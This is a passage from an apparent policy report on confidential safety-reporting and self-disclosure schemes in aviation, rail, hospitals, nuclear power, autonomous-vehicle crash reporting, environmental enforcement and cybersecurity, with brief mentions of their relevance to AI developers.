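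The FAA gives up nothing by promising not to punish a mistake, even a negligent one, that it would otherwise never have heard about. The promise is harder to justify when a pilot knows that radar has recorded her mistake and reports it only to keep her licence. The FAA then gives up a penalty that might have deterred other pilots, in exchange for an account of why the mistake happened. That exchange is probably worthwhile in aviation, where a careless pilot also risks her own life, but less obviously so where the person who makes the mistake isn't endangered by it.

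The waiver is also less generous in practice than on paper. *Legal Briefing*, from the pilots' association AOPA, describes a pilot who flew into cloud without clearance, came close to another aircraft and filed a report. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which hears pilots' appeals, refused him the waiver because he could have foreseen the bad weather and avoided it. The word "foreseeable" does not appear in the FAA's conditions. The decision makes it harder to use ASRS as cover for carelessness, but it also leaves pilots unsure of protection when they decide whether to report.

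### Twelve thousand reports and 35 alerts

NASA received about 400 reports a month in the early days of ASRS. It now usually receives more than 10,000 a month, and the total has passed 2.3 million. It received 11,992 in June 2026, according to NASA's *General Aviation in Complex Airspace* (2026). These included 5,792 from airline and air-taxi pilots, 2,022 from flight attendants, 432 from controllers and 289 from mechanics.

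When a report describes a hazard that somebody could remove, such as a faulty navigation aid or a confusing procedure, NASA alerts whoever has the authority to act. In 2023, for example, it warned that a pilots' chart and a controllers' chart gave different directions for the same holding pattern, the loop that aircraft fly while they wait. An FAA office confirmed the discrepancy and arranged to correct the charts. NASA has no authority over airports, airlines or the FAA. This independence makes people willing to report, but it also means that NASA has to rely on others to fix the hazards they describe.

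NASA issued 35 alerts in June 2026, roughly one for every 340 reports it received. Between 2006 and 2015, it issued 2,212 alerts and received 939 responses, or 42% (NASA, 2016). An earlier presentation found that 27% of responses reported action because of the alert (NASA, 2013). If both figures hold for the same period, about one alert in nine led to action that NASA heard about, though some recipients may have fixed the problem without replying.

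Someone at ASRS reads every report, but most reports get little more than that first reading. Analysts chose about 13% of the reports from 2008 to 2011 for full entry in the public database, according to the Flight Safety Foundation, a non-profit group. Linda Connell, then the director of ASRS, told the foundation that flat funding limited how many they could select. Intake has roughly doubled since then.

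Reading a report does not fix the hazard it describes. In the August 2026 issue of its newsletter, NASA published a controller's plea about an approach to Teterboro Airport in New Jersey, where small aircraft whose pilots are not talking to controllers can cross the path of descending jets. "Controllers have been screaming about this for years," the controller wrote. NASA does not verify the reports it publishes, but if the controller is right, controllers had known about the hazard for years and it had not been fixed.

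ASRS does better at spreading what it learns. Anyone can search the de-identified reports in its database, and its newsletter, *CALLBACK*, gets about 1.5 million reads a year. Reports to ASRS contributed to the "sterile cockpit" rule of 1981, which bars crews from non-essential activity during critical phases of flight. They also contributed to renaming the pilot who is not at the controls from "pilot not flying" to "pilot monitoring", which better describes the job. NASA admits nobody can count the accidents such changes have prevented.

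### How other schemes changed the design

Britain copied the idea for aviation in 1982 and Canada in 1985. Other industries have followed, and researchers have proposed a similar exchange for AI developers. The later schemes mostly keep the confidentiality but change who reads the report and what the reporter gets in return.

An ASRS report goes to an outside body that cannot retrain a crew or rewrite an airline's manual. In an Aviation Safety Action Program (ASAP), employees report instead to a programme at their own airline or repair station. The aim, according to the Federal Aviation Administration's *Aviation Safety Action Program* (2020), is to find possible precursors to accidents. A joint review committee, usually one person each from management, the union and the FAA, decides whether to accept a report. If it does, the FAA does not penalise the employee, who may have to complete extra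 training. Deliberate disregard for safety, crimes, falsification, and drug or alcohol use fall outside the protection. (Airlines that want to own up to their own violations use a separate FAA programme.)

The ASAP committee can get a problem fixed much faster than NASA can, and its members know the airline's routes and equipment. However, the report stays inside the company unless the airline chooses to pass a copy to ASRS, where more people can learn from it. Employees must also trust a committee that includes both their employer and their regulator.

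European Regulation 376/2014 sets deadlines for compulsory aviation reports. Staff have 72 hours to report, and their employer has another 72 hours to notify the authority. Preliminary results are due within 30 days and, in principle, final results within three months. The regulation also requires every organisation to adopt just-culture rules after consulting its staff. Employers may not punish people on the basis of their reports, and governments may not pursue inadvertent violations that they know about only because someone reported them. Neither protection covers wilful misconduct, or a serious disregard of an obvious risk combined with a profound failure of professional responsibility.

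The American waiver is more generous in one way, because it applies even if the pilot's violation has already been detected on radar. The European rules do more to protect pilots from their employers, who are not bound by the FAA's waiver. But those rules leave national criminal law in place, so a pilot whose airline treats a mistake as honest may still be prosecuted for it.

Somebody has to decide which mistakes are honest. James Reason, in *Managing the Risks of Organizational Accidents* (1997), recommends asking whether a colleague with the same training would probably have done the same thing in the same circumstances. If so, punishing the individual will do little to stop the next person. The test works well for a worker who confuses two identical valves, but badly where everyone routinely breaks a rule, because the colleague would have broken it too. Sidney Dekker argues in *Just Culture*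 (2007) that any line between acceptable and unacceptable behaviour is a matter of judgement, so staff care a great deal about who draws it. Unlike ASRS, ASAP gives the union a say in drawing that line, through its committee.

American railways combined parts of both aviation schemes in the Confidential Close Call Reporting System (C3RS), which began as a pilot in 2007. NASA receives and de-identifies the reports and passes them to a peer review team of union members, managers and inspectors from the Federal Railroad Administration (FRA), the rail regulator. The team looks for root causes and proposes fixes. NASA explains that employees get relief from both railway discipline and FRA enforcement, on terms that the railway, the unions and the FRA negotiate for each site.

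Britain's rail scheme, CIRAS, offers no immunity. It began at ScotRail in 1996 and became national after the Ladbroke Grove crash of 1999. A worker tells CIRAS about a concern, often one that managers have already heard but not dealt with. CIRAS removes the worker's identity, sends the concern to the company responsible and passes the company's answer back to the worker. This suits a worker worried about a badly sited signal, but it offers less to a driver who has just passed that signal at red, because hiding the driver's name is little help if the signalling equipment has recorded the event.

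Hospitals worry more about lawsuits than about regulators. A 2005 US law therefore created patient safety organisations, outside bodies to which hospitals can send reports of harm and near misses. Courts generally can't obtain the material that a hospital prepares for such an organisation, but they can still obtain the patient's medical record. The organisations pool reports from many hospitals, look for patterns and send back recommendations.

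| Scheme | Who reads the report first | Main protection for the reporter | Who can fix the problem |
|---|---|---|---|
| ASRS | NASA | Waiver of FAA penalties | The FAA, airports, airlines and manufacturers, if an alert persuades them |
| ASAP | A programme inside the company, then the joint committee | No FAA penalty once the committee accepts the report | The company |
| European aviation law | Usually the employer | Legal limits on punishment by employer and state | The employer, under the authority's supervision |
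| C3RS | NASA, then the peer review team | No discipline by the railway or FRA enforcement | The railway |
| CIRAS | CIRAS staff | The employer does not learn the name | The company responsible |
| Patient safety organisations | The hospital, then the outside body | Legal privilege for the material | The hospital |

### Why more reports can mean fewer incidents

All these schemes produce numbers, and people are tempted to read them as a measure of safety. The number of reports depends on how many events happen and on what share of them people report. An airline might have these figures for one kind of event in two successive years:

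| | Year 1 | Year 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Flights | 500,000 | 500,000 |
| Actual events | 1,000 | 800 |
| Share that staff report | 10% | 25% |
| Reports | 100 | 200 |
| Actual events per 1,000 flights | 2.0 | 1.6 |

Reports at this airline doubled from 100 to 200 although flying became safer. The number of events fell by 20%, but the share reported rose to 2.5 times its old level (0.8 × 2.5 = 2). Someone who sees only the number of reports can't tell this airline from one where events doubled. A manager who gets a bonus for fewer reports could also earn it by frightening staff out of reporting.

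The Air Charter Safety Foundation (ACSF), which runs an ASAP for charter operators, had the opposite problem in 2025, when monthly reports fell from 210 in January to 146 in June. ACSF's *ASAP Mid Year Safety Review* (2025) suggested that winter weather and holiday traffic had raised the early figures, that safety might have improved, and that members might be reporting less. The foundation cannot tell from its counts which of these mattered most.

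Reports to ASRS fell from 107,879 in 2019 to 65,656 in 2020, when the pandemic stopped much of the world's flying. Dividing by the number of flights would correct for the drop in flying, but not for changes in people's willingness to report. NASA warns that near-collisions may seem more common in one area only because pilots there know more about ASRS, and that such biases cannot be fully measured.

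As NASA points out, the counts do give a minimum number of incidents. If ASRS has received reports of 200 separate near-collisions at an airport, at least about 200 probably happened, though nobody has verified the reports. That is enough for many purposes. For example, one good report can show that a chart is wrong, and the chart can be corrected without knowing how many pilots misread it. Reports also explain what people saw, expected and misunderstood, which radar cannot record. They are useful for finding and understanding hazards, but not for comparing airlines or judging whether safety is improving.

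### Penalties and definitions

The share of incidents that people report depends partly on whether they expect to be detected. Michal Tamuz, an organisational researcher, studied this effect in *The Impact of Computer Surveillance on Air Safety Reporting* (1987). In the 1980s the FAA gave control centres software that flagged aircraft flying too close together. Pilots and controllers could no longer hope that such events would go unnoticed, and reports to ASRS rose. Pilots gain little from the immunity rule if they think nobody saw their mistake, but once they know a computer recorded it, they have a reason to report within 10 days to protect their licences.

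This makes it harder to estimate how much goes unreported. An analyst would naturally compare the reports with an independent record. Suppose the software flags 400 events and pilots report 200 of them. If the analyst assumes that pilots also report half of the events the software cannot detect, the estimate will be far too low, because pilots filed many of those 200 reports for fear that the software had recorded the events. If pilots report only 5% of the undetected events, 50 reports represent 1,000 events, not 100.

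Definitions of error affect reporting as much as penalties do. For *Defining and Classifying Medical Error* (2004), Tamuz, Eric Thomas and a colleague interviewed staff at a teaching hospital, focusing on its pharmacy. They found that how staff classified an event affected whether they had a reason to report it and who analysed it. If a pharmacist spots a wrong dose before it reaches the patient, the hospital can record a medication error by the doctor or a successful intervention by the pharmacist. Staff will find the second much easier to record. The study also found that routines that helped the pharmacy learn from its own records could reduce how much the rest of the hospital learned about errors. It covered only one hospital, so it cannot show how common this is.

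### How much harm hospitals capture

Measuring the share of events that people report requires finding the events without relying on those reports. The inspector general of the US Department of Health and Human Services (HHS), an internal watchdog, did this for hospitals. It identified harm to patients in Medicare, the public insurance scheme mainly for older people, and then asked the hospitals what their own systems had recorded.

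*Hospital Incident Reporting Systems Do Not Capture Most Patient Harm* (HHS Office of Inspector General, 2012) estimated that staff had reported only 14% of harm events among patients discharged in October 2008 to hospital incident reporting systems. All 189 hospitals in the survey had such a system. Administrators said that staff had not thought of 62% of all the events as something to report, so fear of punishment was not their main explanation. They said another 25% were of a kind that staff usually reported but had not reported this time.

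The follow-up, the HHS Office of Inspector General's *Hospitals Did Not Capture Half of Patient Harm Events*, appeared in July 2025 and covered patients discharged in October 2018. It again attributed many of the omissions to narrow definitions of harm. Fierce Healthcare's *More than half of patient harm events missed by hospital surveillance systems* reports that hospitals had captured 94 of 266 harm events (35%) and missed 49%. The inspector general could not tell whether they had captured the other 16%. Hospitals were no more likely to record severe harm than temporary harm.

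The 2012 study counted only incident reports, while the 2025 study counted any event that a hospital's surveillance had picked up, so the results don't show that staff had become more than twice as willing to report. Reviews of medical records flagged 54% of the captured events and real-time monitoring of patients flagged 40%. Much of the apparent improvement may therefore come from methods that don't rely on voluntary reports.

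Both studies also followed the events after capture:

| | Patients discharged in 2008 | Patients discharged in 2018 |
|---|---|---|
| Captured events with enough information to follow | 40 | 48 |
| Events the hospital investigated | 28 | 17 |
| Events that led to changes | 5 changes of policy | 11 improvements of any kind |

The last row mixes two definitions, so it does not show progress either. But the worry about reports that lead to no action is much more justified here than at ASRS. Hospitals often decided not to investigate because they thought the harm was a known complication or not preventable, but an investigation might have tested that conclusion.

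A legal duty to report did not solve the problem. In the same sample, federal or state rules required hospitals to report 15 of the 94 events they had recorded to an outside authority. The HHS Office of Inspector General's *Hospitals Reported Few Captured Patient Harm Events to CMS and States* found that they had reported only five of the 15. They voluntarily reported seven of the 79 events that no rule covered. These numbers are too small for the exact percentages to mean much. Federal agencies accepted the inspector general's recommendation to agree on common definitions of harm but have not yet carried it out.

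### The railway trials

Rail offers the best evidence on whether confidential reporting prevents accidents, because railways record derailments whether or not anybody volunteers a report. Ranney, Davey and colleagues (2019), in *Confidential Close Call Reporting System (C3RS) Lessons Learned Evaluation*, followed the first four C3RS sites, at Union Pacific, Canadian Pacific, New Jersey Transit and Amtrak. Derailments fell at three sites, disciplinary hearings at two and injuries at one. Safety culture improved at all four. At one site, derailments caused by human factors fell by 41%. At another, derailments were 30% lower when staff used the system most.

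These are large effects, and the fall in derailments could not have come from people reporting less. The evidence is still weaker than it looks, because there were only four sites, all of which had agreed to take part, and other safety measures could have changed at the same time. The link with heavy use at the second site is suggestive, but a manager who encourages reporting may also be enforcing speed limits. The FRA sponsored both C3RS and the evaluation, and one of the evaluation's five authors worked there.

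A newer pilot shows how much confidential reporting depends on trust. The Federal Railroad Administration's *Formative Evaluation of a Class I Railroad C3RS Pilot Demonstration* (2026) describes a pilot for engineers and conductors at three terminals of one of the largest freight railways. Employees doubted that their reports would stay confidential or that the railway would refrain from disciplining them. The pilot was due to last 12 months, and the railway had dropped earlier safety initiatives after a year, so employees had reason to expect that this one would end too. Training took place over two days, in the gaps between jobs, and missed anyone who was off work or joined later. Reporting varied between the terminals, and many reports contained too little detail for the review teams to analyse easily.

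Each terminal had its own review team, which understood local conditions well but rarely considered the rest of the railway. One team found that outdated terminology was causing a safety problem and corrected it locally. When the evaluators asked, the team agreed that other terminals probably had the same problem, but it had not proposed a wider correction. By contrast, United had warned all of its own pilots about the approach to Dulles.

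Lessons from C3RS also do not easily reach railways outside the scheme. The GAO, the auditing arm of Congress, found that the FRA and NASA fell short of leading practice in sharing the system's safety information with the industry. Only 23 railways were taking part in August 2022. The others had no peer review team to tell them what participants had found, and C3RS informed the wider industry less well than ASRS does in aviation through its public database and newsletter.

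All the largest freight railways promised to join C3RS in March 2023, a month after a train carrying toxic chemicals derailed in East Palestine, Ohio. Kelley (2025) reported for the Howard Center for Investigative Journalism that none had fully done so by August 2025. BNSF and Norfolk Southern had started partial trials, and a federal working group meant to negotiate the terms had disbanded. The railways complained that C3RS was cumbersome and no better than their own internal systems. The paperwork may be cumbersome, but an internal system cannot protect employees from the regulator and does not send reports to an outside body first.

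The FRA has since made joining a little easier, though it remains voluntary. Participating railways used to rely on waivers from the rules on certifying engineers and conductors, and the FRA's *Qualification and Certification of Locomotive Engineers and Conductors* turns those waivers into regulation.

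## Companies reporting on themselves: peer exchange, secrecy and redaction

The freight railways that promised to join C3RS and then held back were weighing risks to the company, which removing a driver's name from a report does little to reduce. A company that reports its own failure faces four main risks. Competitors may learn how its product works or where it is weak, injured people may use the report in court, investors may sell their shares, and the regulator may fine the company or stop it operating. In the disclosure model, all four are part of D, the cost of disclosing, but they need different remedies. For example, a regulator's promise of leniency doesn't bind a jury, and keeping a report out of the newspapers doesn't protect the company from a regulator who has already read it.

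### Nuclear plants and their shared risk

The 1979 accident at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania alarmed every American utility that owned a reactor. A presidential commission concluded that meeting the regulator's requirements was not enough, and told the industry to set and police its own standards of excellence. The utilities responded by founding the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO). GAO's *NRC's Relationship With the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations* (1991) describes its early years. INPO cannot make rules or fine anyone. It relies on comparing its members and passing on what they learn.

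INPO collects accounts of events at members' plants, picks out those that could happen elsewhere and warns the other operators. Airlines had no such system before the crash of TWA Flight 514. In February 1990, for example, INPO reported trouble with a type of low-pressure relief valve. Staff at the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) had noticed that three plants had set the valve's nozzle wrongly, which could make the valve leak and disable the safety system attached to it. INPO's reports depend on frank comments from plant employees. INPO gives the reports to its members and the NRC on condition that nobody passes them on without its consent.

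INPO also sends teams to evaluate each plant, about every 17 months at the time of GAO's study. The teams judge the plant against standards above the legal minimum, and INPO rates it from 1, the best, to 5. INPO shares the ratings with the chief executives of other utilities but not with the public. The executives must attend a meeting to discuss the evaluations, according to Claims Journal's *Nuclear Safety Model May Prove Useful for Oil Industry* (2010). Michael Morris, then chairman of American Electric Power, said he always knew what was going on at the company's two reactors but knew less about its coal-fired units. The American Nuclear Society's *Jeff Place on INPO's strategy for industry growth* (2026) describes a digital platform on which members can now also compare their reactors with the rest of the industry.

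Rees, in *Hostages of Each Other* (1994), describes the result as a surprising success for self-regulation. The operators were hostages of each other because an accident at the worst-run plant could turn the public against all of them. Under the Price-Anderson Act, all reactor operators also contribute to compensation if the damages from an accident at one plant exceed that plant's own insurance. Devanney, who writes a polemical blog about nuclear power, claims that a plant outside INPO would find it nearly impossible to get insurance. GAO's findings give this some support. Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited, a utility-sponsored group that insures the plants' property and the cost of replacement power, received INPO's evaluations, though the plants' liability insurers did not.

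INPO told GAO that publishing its evaluations would make plant staff less candid, and that a utility facing public criticism would aim to meet the rules rather than exceed them. The argument is plausible, because the evaluations list ways a plant falls short of excellence, and a newspaper could easily present these as dangers. But it is hard to test while every evaluation stays secret.

The NRC was publishing about 90 notices a year about problems that might affect other plants. GAO found that in about 12 cases over two years, including the relief valve, the NRC dropped a notice because INPO had already warned the industry privately. This made little difference to operators. The public could still read the plants' own reports of many of these events, but could not learn that the regulator thought other plants might have the same problem. GAO recommended that the NRC issue its notices even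 when INPO had already issued a warning.

American reactors became more reliable. Unplanned automatic shutdowns fell from about seven per reactor in 1980 to fewer than two in 1990. INPO's contribution is hard to isolate because every American operator belonged to it, so there were no non-members to compare. The NRC also tightened its requirements after Three Mile Island, and utilities had a financial reason to prevent shutdowns because they lose revenue whenever a reactor stops.

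Peer pressure failed at least once. INPO had privately criticised the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania for years, with little effect. In March 1987 the NRC ordered the plant to shut down because operators had been sleeping on duty. INPO then condemned the owner's management much more forcefully, and the company's chairman and president left in 1988. INPO's private criticism had more effect once the regulator had shown that it would close a plant.

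A regulator can weaken that threat by relying on the private inspections. In 1982 the NRC cut its special inspections of plant management from 10 a year to between three and six, because INPO was doing similar work. By 1991 it had separated its inspections from INPO's again. Its resident inspectors had to read INPO's evaluations and check that the utility had reported every significant safety problem in them to the NRC, but they could not take copies of the evaluations or base enforcement on them. This let INPO keep its opinion of a plant secret without letting the utility use INPO to hide a serious defect from the regulator. The two bodies still work together and jointly prepared the NRC's *The United States of America Tenth National Report* (2026) on nuclear safety.

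*Voluntary Industry Initiatives in Frontier AI Governance* (Simpson, Ortega and Trager, 2025) draws lessons for AI consortia from nuclear power and aviation. INPO is hard to copy because most utilities in the 1980s sold electricity in separate territories, so they could help one another without losing customers. Frontier AI developers compete for the same customers, so an exchange such as the Frontier Model Forum's has to deal with its members' fear of losing business by helping a competitor.

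### What a regulator may keep from the public

Under the Freedom of Information Act (FOIA), anyone may ask an American federal agency for its records, so information that a company gives its regulator may become public. Exemption 4 lets agencies withhold trade secrets and confidential commercial or financial information. Much of the argument over the exemption has been about what "confidential" means, and one of the main cases concerned INPO's event reports.

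The Critical Mass Energy Project, a campaign group, asked the NRC for the reports in 1984. In *Critical Mass Energy Project, Appellant v. Nuclear Regulatory Commission* (1987), the D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington, found that the NRC had not yet justified withholding them. Judge Ruth Bader Ginsburg, later a Supreme Court justice, wrote the opinion. The Department of Justice's *Significant New Decisions* (1991) records that the NRC then argued that publication would create "antagonism" and make its work harder, and that the appeals court overturned a second ruling in the NRC's favour. The full court reheard the case and, in *Critical Mass Energy Project v. Nuclear Regulatory Com'n* (1992), decided by seven votes to four that the reports could stay secret, with Ginsburg writing the dissent.

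The majority kept the existing test for information that companies have to provide, and created an easier one for information that they volunteer. In *Food Marketing Institute v. Argus Leader Media* (2019), which arose after a South Dakota newspaper asked how much each shop took in food stamps, the Supreme Court replaced the older of the two tests.

| Decision | Which information | When it counts as confidential |
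|---|---|---|
| *National Parks* (1974) | At first all; after 1992 only what companies must provide | Release would probably make it harder for the government to get such information, or substantially harm the provider's competitive position |
| *Critical Mass* (1992) | What companies volunteer | The provider would not customarily make it public |
| *Argus Leader* (2019) | Both | At least when the owner customarily and actually keeps it private, and the government has given an assurance of privacy |

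The *Critical Mass* rule has a sensible purpose, because a company that nobody can compel to report may stop reporting if the agency publishes what it sends. But the rule also tempts agencies to accept voluntary reports when they could have demanded them. The campaign group raised this objection, and the majority answered that FOIA does not require agencies to use their powers in the way that gives the public the most information.

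*Argus Leader* made secrecy easier to defend for compulsory reports too. A company no longer has to show substantial competitive harm, and it can support its case by showing that it usually keeps the information private. The Supreme Court left open whether the government must also have promised to keep the information private. Lower courts have since held that such a promise is not always required, according to Crowell & Moring's *Multiple Post-Argus Decisions Hold No "Assurance of Confidentiality" Required*. "Commercial" can also be interpreted broadly. Ford cited *Argus Leader* in a request to the road-safety regulator, NHTSA, and argued that information about its internal processes was commercial because those processes are integral to its business.

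A 2016 amendment to FOIA partly restores the requirement to consider harm. Unless another law forbids release, an agency may withhold a record only if it reasonably foresees that release would harm an interest that the exemption protects. This requirement was not much of an obstacle in the case summarised in the Department of Justice's *Greenspan v. DOT* (2025). A judge accepted that releasing certain records would harm Tesla even though similar data were already public, partly because competitors could combine the two.

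Judges who apply these tests consider the provider's interests, and sometimes the government's, but not the benefit of disclosure to everyone else, including how much safer the public would be with the information.

### Crash reports with the story removed

Since 2021, NHTSA has required certain companies to report crashes involving automated driving. Its Standing General Order names 106 manufacturers and operators. It covers driverless systems and "Level 2" driver assistance, in which the car steers and controls its speed while a human supervises. A crash counts if it happened on a public road and the system was on at any point in the 30 seconds before. The current version took effect in June 2025. NHTSA's *Agency Information Collection Activities; Submission to the Office of Management and Budget* (2026) sets out what companies must report.

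| | Driverless systems | Level 2 driver assistance |
|---|---|---|
| Within five days of learning of the crash | A death, someone taken to hospital, an air bag deployed, a pedestrian, cyclist or similar road user struck, or a vehicle towed away | The same, except for towing |
| By the 15th of the following month | Other crashes with property damage, if it probably exceeds $1,000, no other vehicle was involved, or the automated vehicle did the striking | Nothing |
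| Near misses | Nothing | Nothing |

NHTSA publishes the reports every month, but companies may claim three fields as confidential business information: the version of the driving system, whether the car was within its operational design domain (the conditions in which the system is meant to work), and the narrative of what happened. Consumer Reports (2026) accepts that some technical details may be trade secrets, but argues that the details of a crash on a public road should hardly ever be treated as such.

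Tesla redacted every crash narrative about its robotaxis for most of a year, while Waymo, Zoox and the other driverless operators published theirs. Readers could see only how many crashes Tesla had reported. Fortune (2026) used that count to calculate that the robotaxis crashed about eight times as often as human drivers, but nobody outside Tesla and NHTSA could tell how many of the crashes were the robotaxis' fault.

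The Washington Post sued for crash data from Tesla's driver-assistance systems. Tesla replied that competitors could use the data to "assess the efficacy" of its hardware and software, The Drive reported. In April 2026 a federal judge largely agreed. The judge found that releasing the narratives and version data would cause competitive harm, but that NHTSA had not shown such harm for the operational design domain, according to Mealey's *Partial Judgment Granted To Tesla In FOIA Dispute Over Vehicle Safety Records* (2026).

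Tesla then lifted the redactions on all 17 of its robotaxi narratives anyway. Electrek's *Tesla finally reveals what happened in 17 'Robotaxi' crashes* lists them, and they can be counted as follows:

- In eight crashes another road user ran into the Tesla, which was standing still in six of them.
- In eight the Tesla hit something stationary, such as a chain, a pole or a parked truck. In two of these a remote human operator was driving.
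- In one a dog ran into the car and then ran off.

The narratives helped Tesla on the whole, because the raw count had made its software look worse than the details did. They also revealed a problem that the count had hidden. Both remote operators had taken over a stopped car and crashed it, one into a fence and the other into a construction barricade. Engadget's *New crash data highlights the slow progress of Tesla's robotaxis* points out that remote staff at other companies usually advise the driving software and don't drive the car. These details could be useful to a competitor, but also to a city deciding whether to allow remote driving.

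Tesla wrote these accounts itself, and NHTSA has declined to require independent verification, which it says would delay reports and add to their cost. The agency checks police reports, news coverage and complaints, and can investigate further. Because it saw the unredacted narratives all along, the redactions did not prevent it from ordering a recall, but they kept everyone else from judging whether it should.

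Tesla still redacts safety information. *Tesla's driver assist faces new pressure after two fatal crashes* (Popa, 2026) describes two deaths in crashes where Teslas had been stationary in live traffic lanes with driver assistance engaged. Tesla redacted the reasons. In November, NHTSA asked Tesla 21 questions about how its new Cybercab meets federal safety standards, and the public version of the answers contained no information, according to *Tesla Swears Cybercab Meets Federal Safety Standards* (Rivers, 2026).

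Some crashes are never reported at all, because a company's duty to report begins only when it receives notice of a crash, from any source. Ford had not designed its vehicle-data programme to transmit crash information. Consumer Reports notes that Ford learned of one fatal crash involving its BlueCruise driver-assistance system two weeks later, from social media, and of another after a month, when federal investigators called. Consumer Reports wants companies that can monitor their vehicles to have a duty to look for crashes. NHTSA kept its definition of notice, but it plans to turn the reporting order into a permanent regulation and may hear the argument again.

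### Device reports outside the public database

A regulator can create the same problem without any claim of business secrecy, as the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) did with medical devices. Device makers normally report malfunctions and injuries one by one, and the FDA publishes the reports in a searchable database called MAUDE. From the late 1990s, the FDA let some makers send periodic summaries of well-known problems instead. This saved work on both sides, but the summaries did not go into MAUDE.

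*Hidden FDA Reports Detail Harm Caused by Scores of Medical Devices* (2019), by Christina Jewett of Kaiser Health News, reported that companies had sent at least 1.1 million incidents through this route since 2016. In 2016 alone, MAUDE showed 84 reports of injuries or malfunctions involving surgical staplers, while the FDA received nearly 10,000 more malfunction reports that the public could not see. A surgeon who checked MAUDE before choosing a stapler would have been badly misled. The FDA ended the programme in 2019 and released the old reports, more than five million in all.

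A summary may be enough for an FDA analyst who already knows about a problem and is watching for a change. The mistake was to assume that nobody else needed the data. Surgeons could not tell that anything was missing, because MAUDE looked complete.

### Leniency for companies that confess

To ease companies' fear of enforcement, regulators have to offer leniency, because secrecy can't protect a company from the regulator it reports to. Under the Federal Aviation Administration's Voluntary Disclosure Reporting Program, an airline that finds it has broken a rule tells the FAA, normally within 24 hours and before the FAA learns of it another way. The violation must have been inadvertent, and the airline must stop it at once and propose a lasting fix that the FAA accepts. The FAA then closes the case with a letter instead of a fine, and generally keeps the disclosure from the public.

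In *Secondary Learning and the Unintended Benefits of Collaborative Mechanisms* (2014), Russell Mills and Dorit Rubinstein Reiss argue that the FAA's voluntary programmes had benefits beyond correcting individual violations, because the airlines and the regulator also learned from working on those violations together. Such learning is valuable but hard to measure, and close cooperation can also go wrong.

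In March 2007 Southwest Airlines told the FAA that it had missed compulsory inspections for fuselage cracks on 46 aircraft. An airline that discloses a violation has to stop it, but Southwest flew the aircraft on another 1,451 flights before inspecting them, and an FAA supervisor allowed this. Six of the aircraft had cracks. After inspectors complained to Congress, the FAA proposed a fine of $10.2 million, and Southwest settled for $7.5 million in 2009. The FAA's disclosure programme got the airline to report the missed inspections, but it failed because the official responsible for checking the correction did not insist on it.

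The US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) makes a similar offer to polluters, but specifies the reduction in penalty more exactly. Its audit policy, introduced in 1995, divides a penalty into one part based on the seriousness of the violation and another that recovers what the company gained from it. The EPA waives all of the first part if the company meets nine conditions. Among other things, the company must find the violation through a systematic audit or compliance programme, disclose it within 21 days and normally correct it within 60. Repeat violations and those causing serious harm do not qualify. If the company meets every condition except systematic discovery, the EPA waives 75% of the part based on seriousness.

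Suppose a factory saves $50,000 by neglecting a filter, and the EPA would add $200,000 for the seriousness of the violation. Ignoring lawsuits and the cost of the repair, the disclosure model gives these results:

| | Cost of disclosing (D) | Cost if the EPA finds out (E) | Disclosure pays if the chance of exposure is above |
|---|---|---|---|
| No leniency | $250,000 | $250,000 | Never |
| All conditions except systematic discovery | $100,000 | $250,000 | 40% |
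| All nine conditions | $50,000 | $250,000 | 20% |

The policy therefore rewards companies for looking for violations as well as for reporting them. But even the full discount gives a factory little reason to report violations if inspectors rarely visit.

In *Coming Clean and Cleaning Up* (2011), Michael Toffel and Jodi Short tested whether companies that report their own violations deserve lighter treatment. They found that regulators shifted inspections and other enforcement away from facilities that had disclosed violations, and that these facilities went on to improve their compliance and environmental performance, which suggests the regulators were right to trust them. Toffel and Short had earlier found that facilities were more likely to disclose violations if regulators had recently inspected them or taken action against them, so the voluntary system, as with INPO, depended on an attentive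 regulator.

Companies may also volunteer the violations that are least damaging to admit. In *Big Field, Small Potatoes* (2004), Alexander Pfaff and Chris William Sanchirico compared self-disclosed violations with those the EPA found itself. The disclosed violations were typically minor, and more often concerned paperwork than emissions. A regulator who relied only on self-disclosures would therefore think an industry cleaner than it was.

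### Lawyers and the forensic report

Neither the FAA nor the EPA can protect a company from lawsuits by the people it has harmed. But American courts generally do not make a party hand over documents that it or its lawyers prepared because of expected litigation, so a company may ask its law firm to commission the technical investigation.

After an intruder stole data on about 106 million people in 2019, Capital One tried to keep the investigation report confidential by having its lawyers commission it. The bank already had an incident-response contract with Mandiant, a security firm, but its outside lawyers signed a new agreement with Mandiant for the same kind of work, and Mandiant reported to them. Customers suing the bank asked for the report. In May 2020 a federal magistrate judge in Virginia ordered Capital One to hand it over, and a district judge upheld the order the next month.

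The magistrate judge concluded that the bank would have obtained a similar report even without a lawsuit. Mandiant did what it had already agreed to do, the bank first paid Mandiant from a budget for business expenses, and about 50 employees, four regulators and an accounting firm received the report. In effect, a company that uses a report to fix its systems and inform its regulators makes it harder to keep that report from its opponents in a lawsuit.

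Daniel Schwarcz, Josephine Wolff and Daniel Woods interviewed more than 60 people in the field for *How Privilege Undermines Cybersecurity* (2023). They found that lawyers often tell forensic firms not to recommend improvements, limit who inside the company may read the findings, and sometimes prefer that nobody write a report. As a result, engineers trying to prevent another intrusion may be unable to read the best account of what happened. Interviews cannot show how common these practices are, but some of the people who described them also take part in them.

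Hospitals' reports to patient safety organisations are legally privileged. A similar rule for companies could protect their analysis of an incident while leaving the logs and other facts open to both sides in a lawsuit. Victims would still lose access to the analysis, and they may lack the money or expertise to redo it.

### Telling other targets, and telling investors

Congress gave companies a narrower protection in the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015. The act protects companies from lawsuits for sharing technical signs of an attack, such as the address of a server the attackers use, provided they follow its rules on removing personal information. Companies can also exchange these signs with each other without breaking competition law. If a company shares them with the government, FOIA does not require the government to release them, and agencies generally cannot use them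 to take enforcement action against the company.

The Act addresses several fears at once because it covers so little. Other companies can use the address of an attacker's server to block it, and the address reveals almost nothing about the victim's mistakes. They would often learn more from an explanation of why the victim took six months to notice the intruder, but the Act would leave much of that explanation unprotected.

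The protections have also become unreliable. They expired at the end of September 2025, and Congress revived them that November and later extended them to 30 September 2026. Information shared while the law was in force stays protected, but a company sharing anything new after that date must first check whether Congress has renewed the law again. If security staff have to call a lawyer first, they will take longer to warn other companies.

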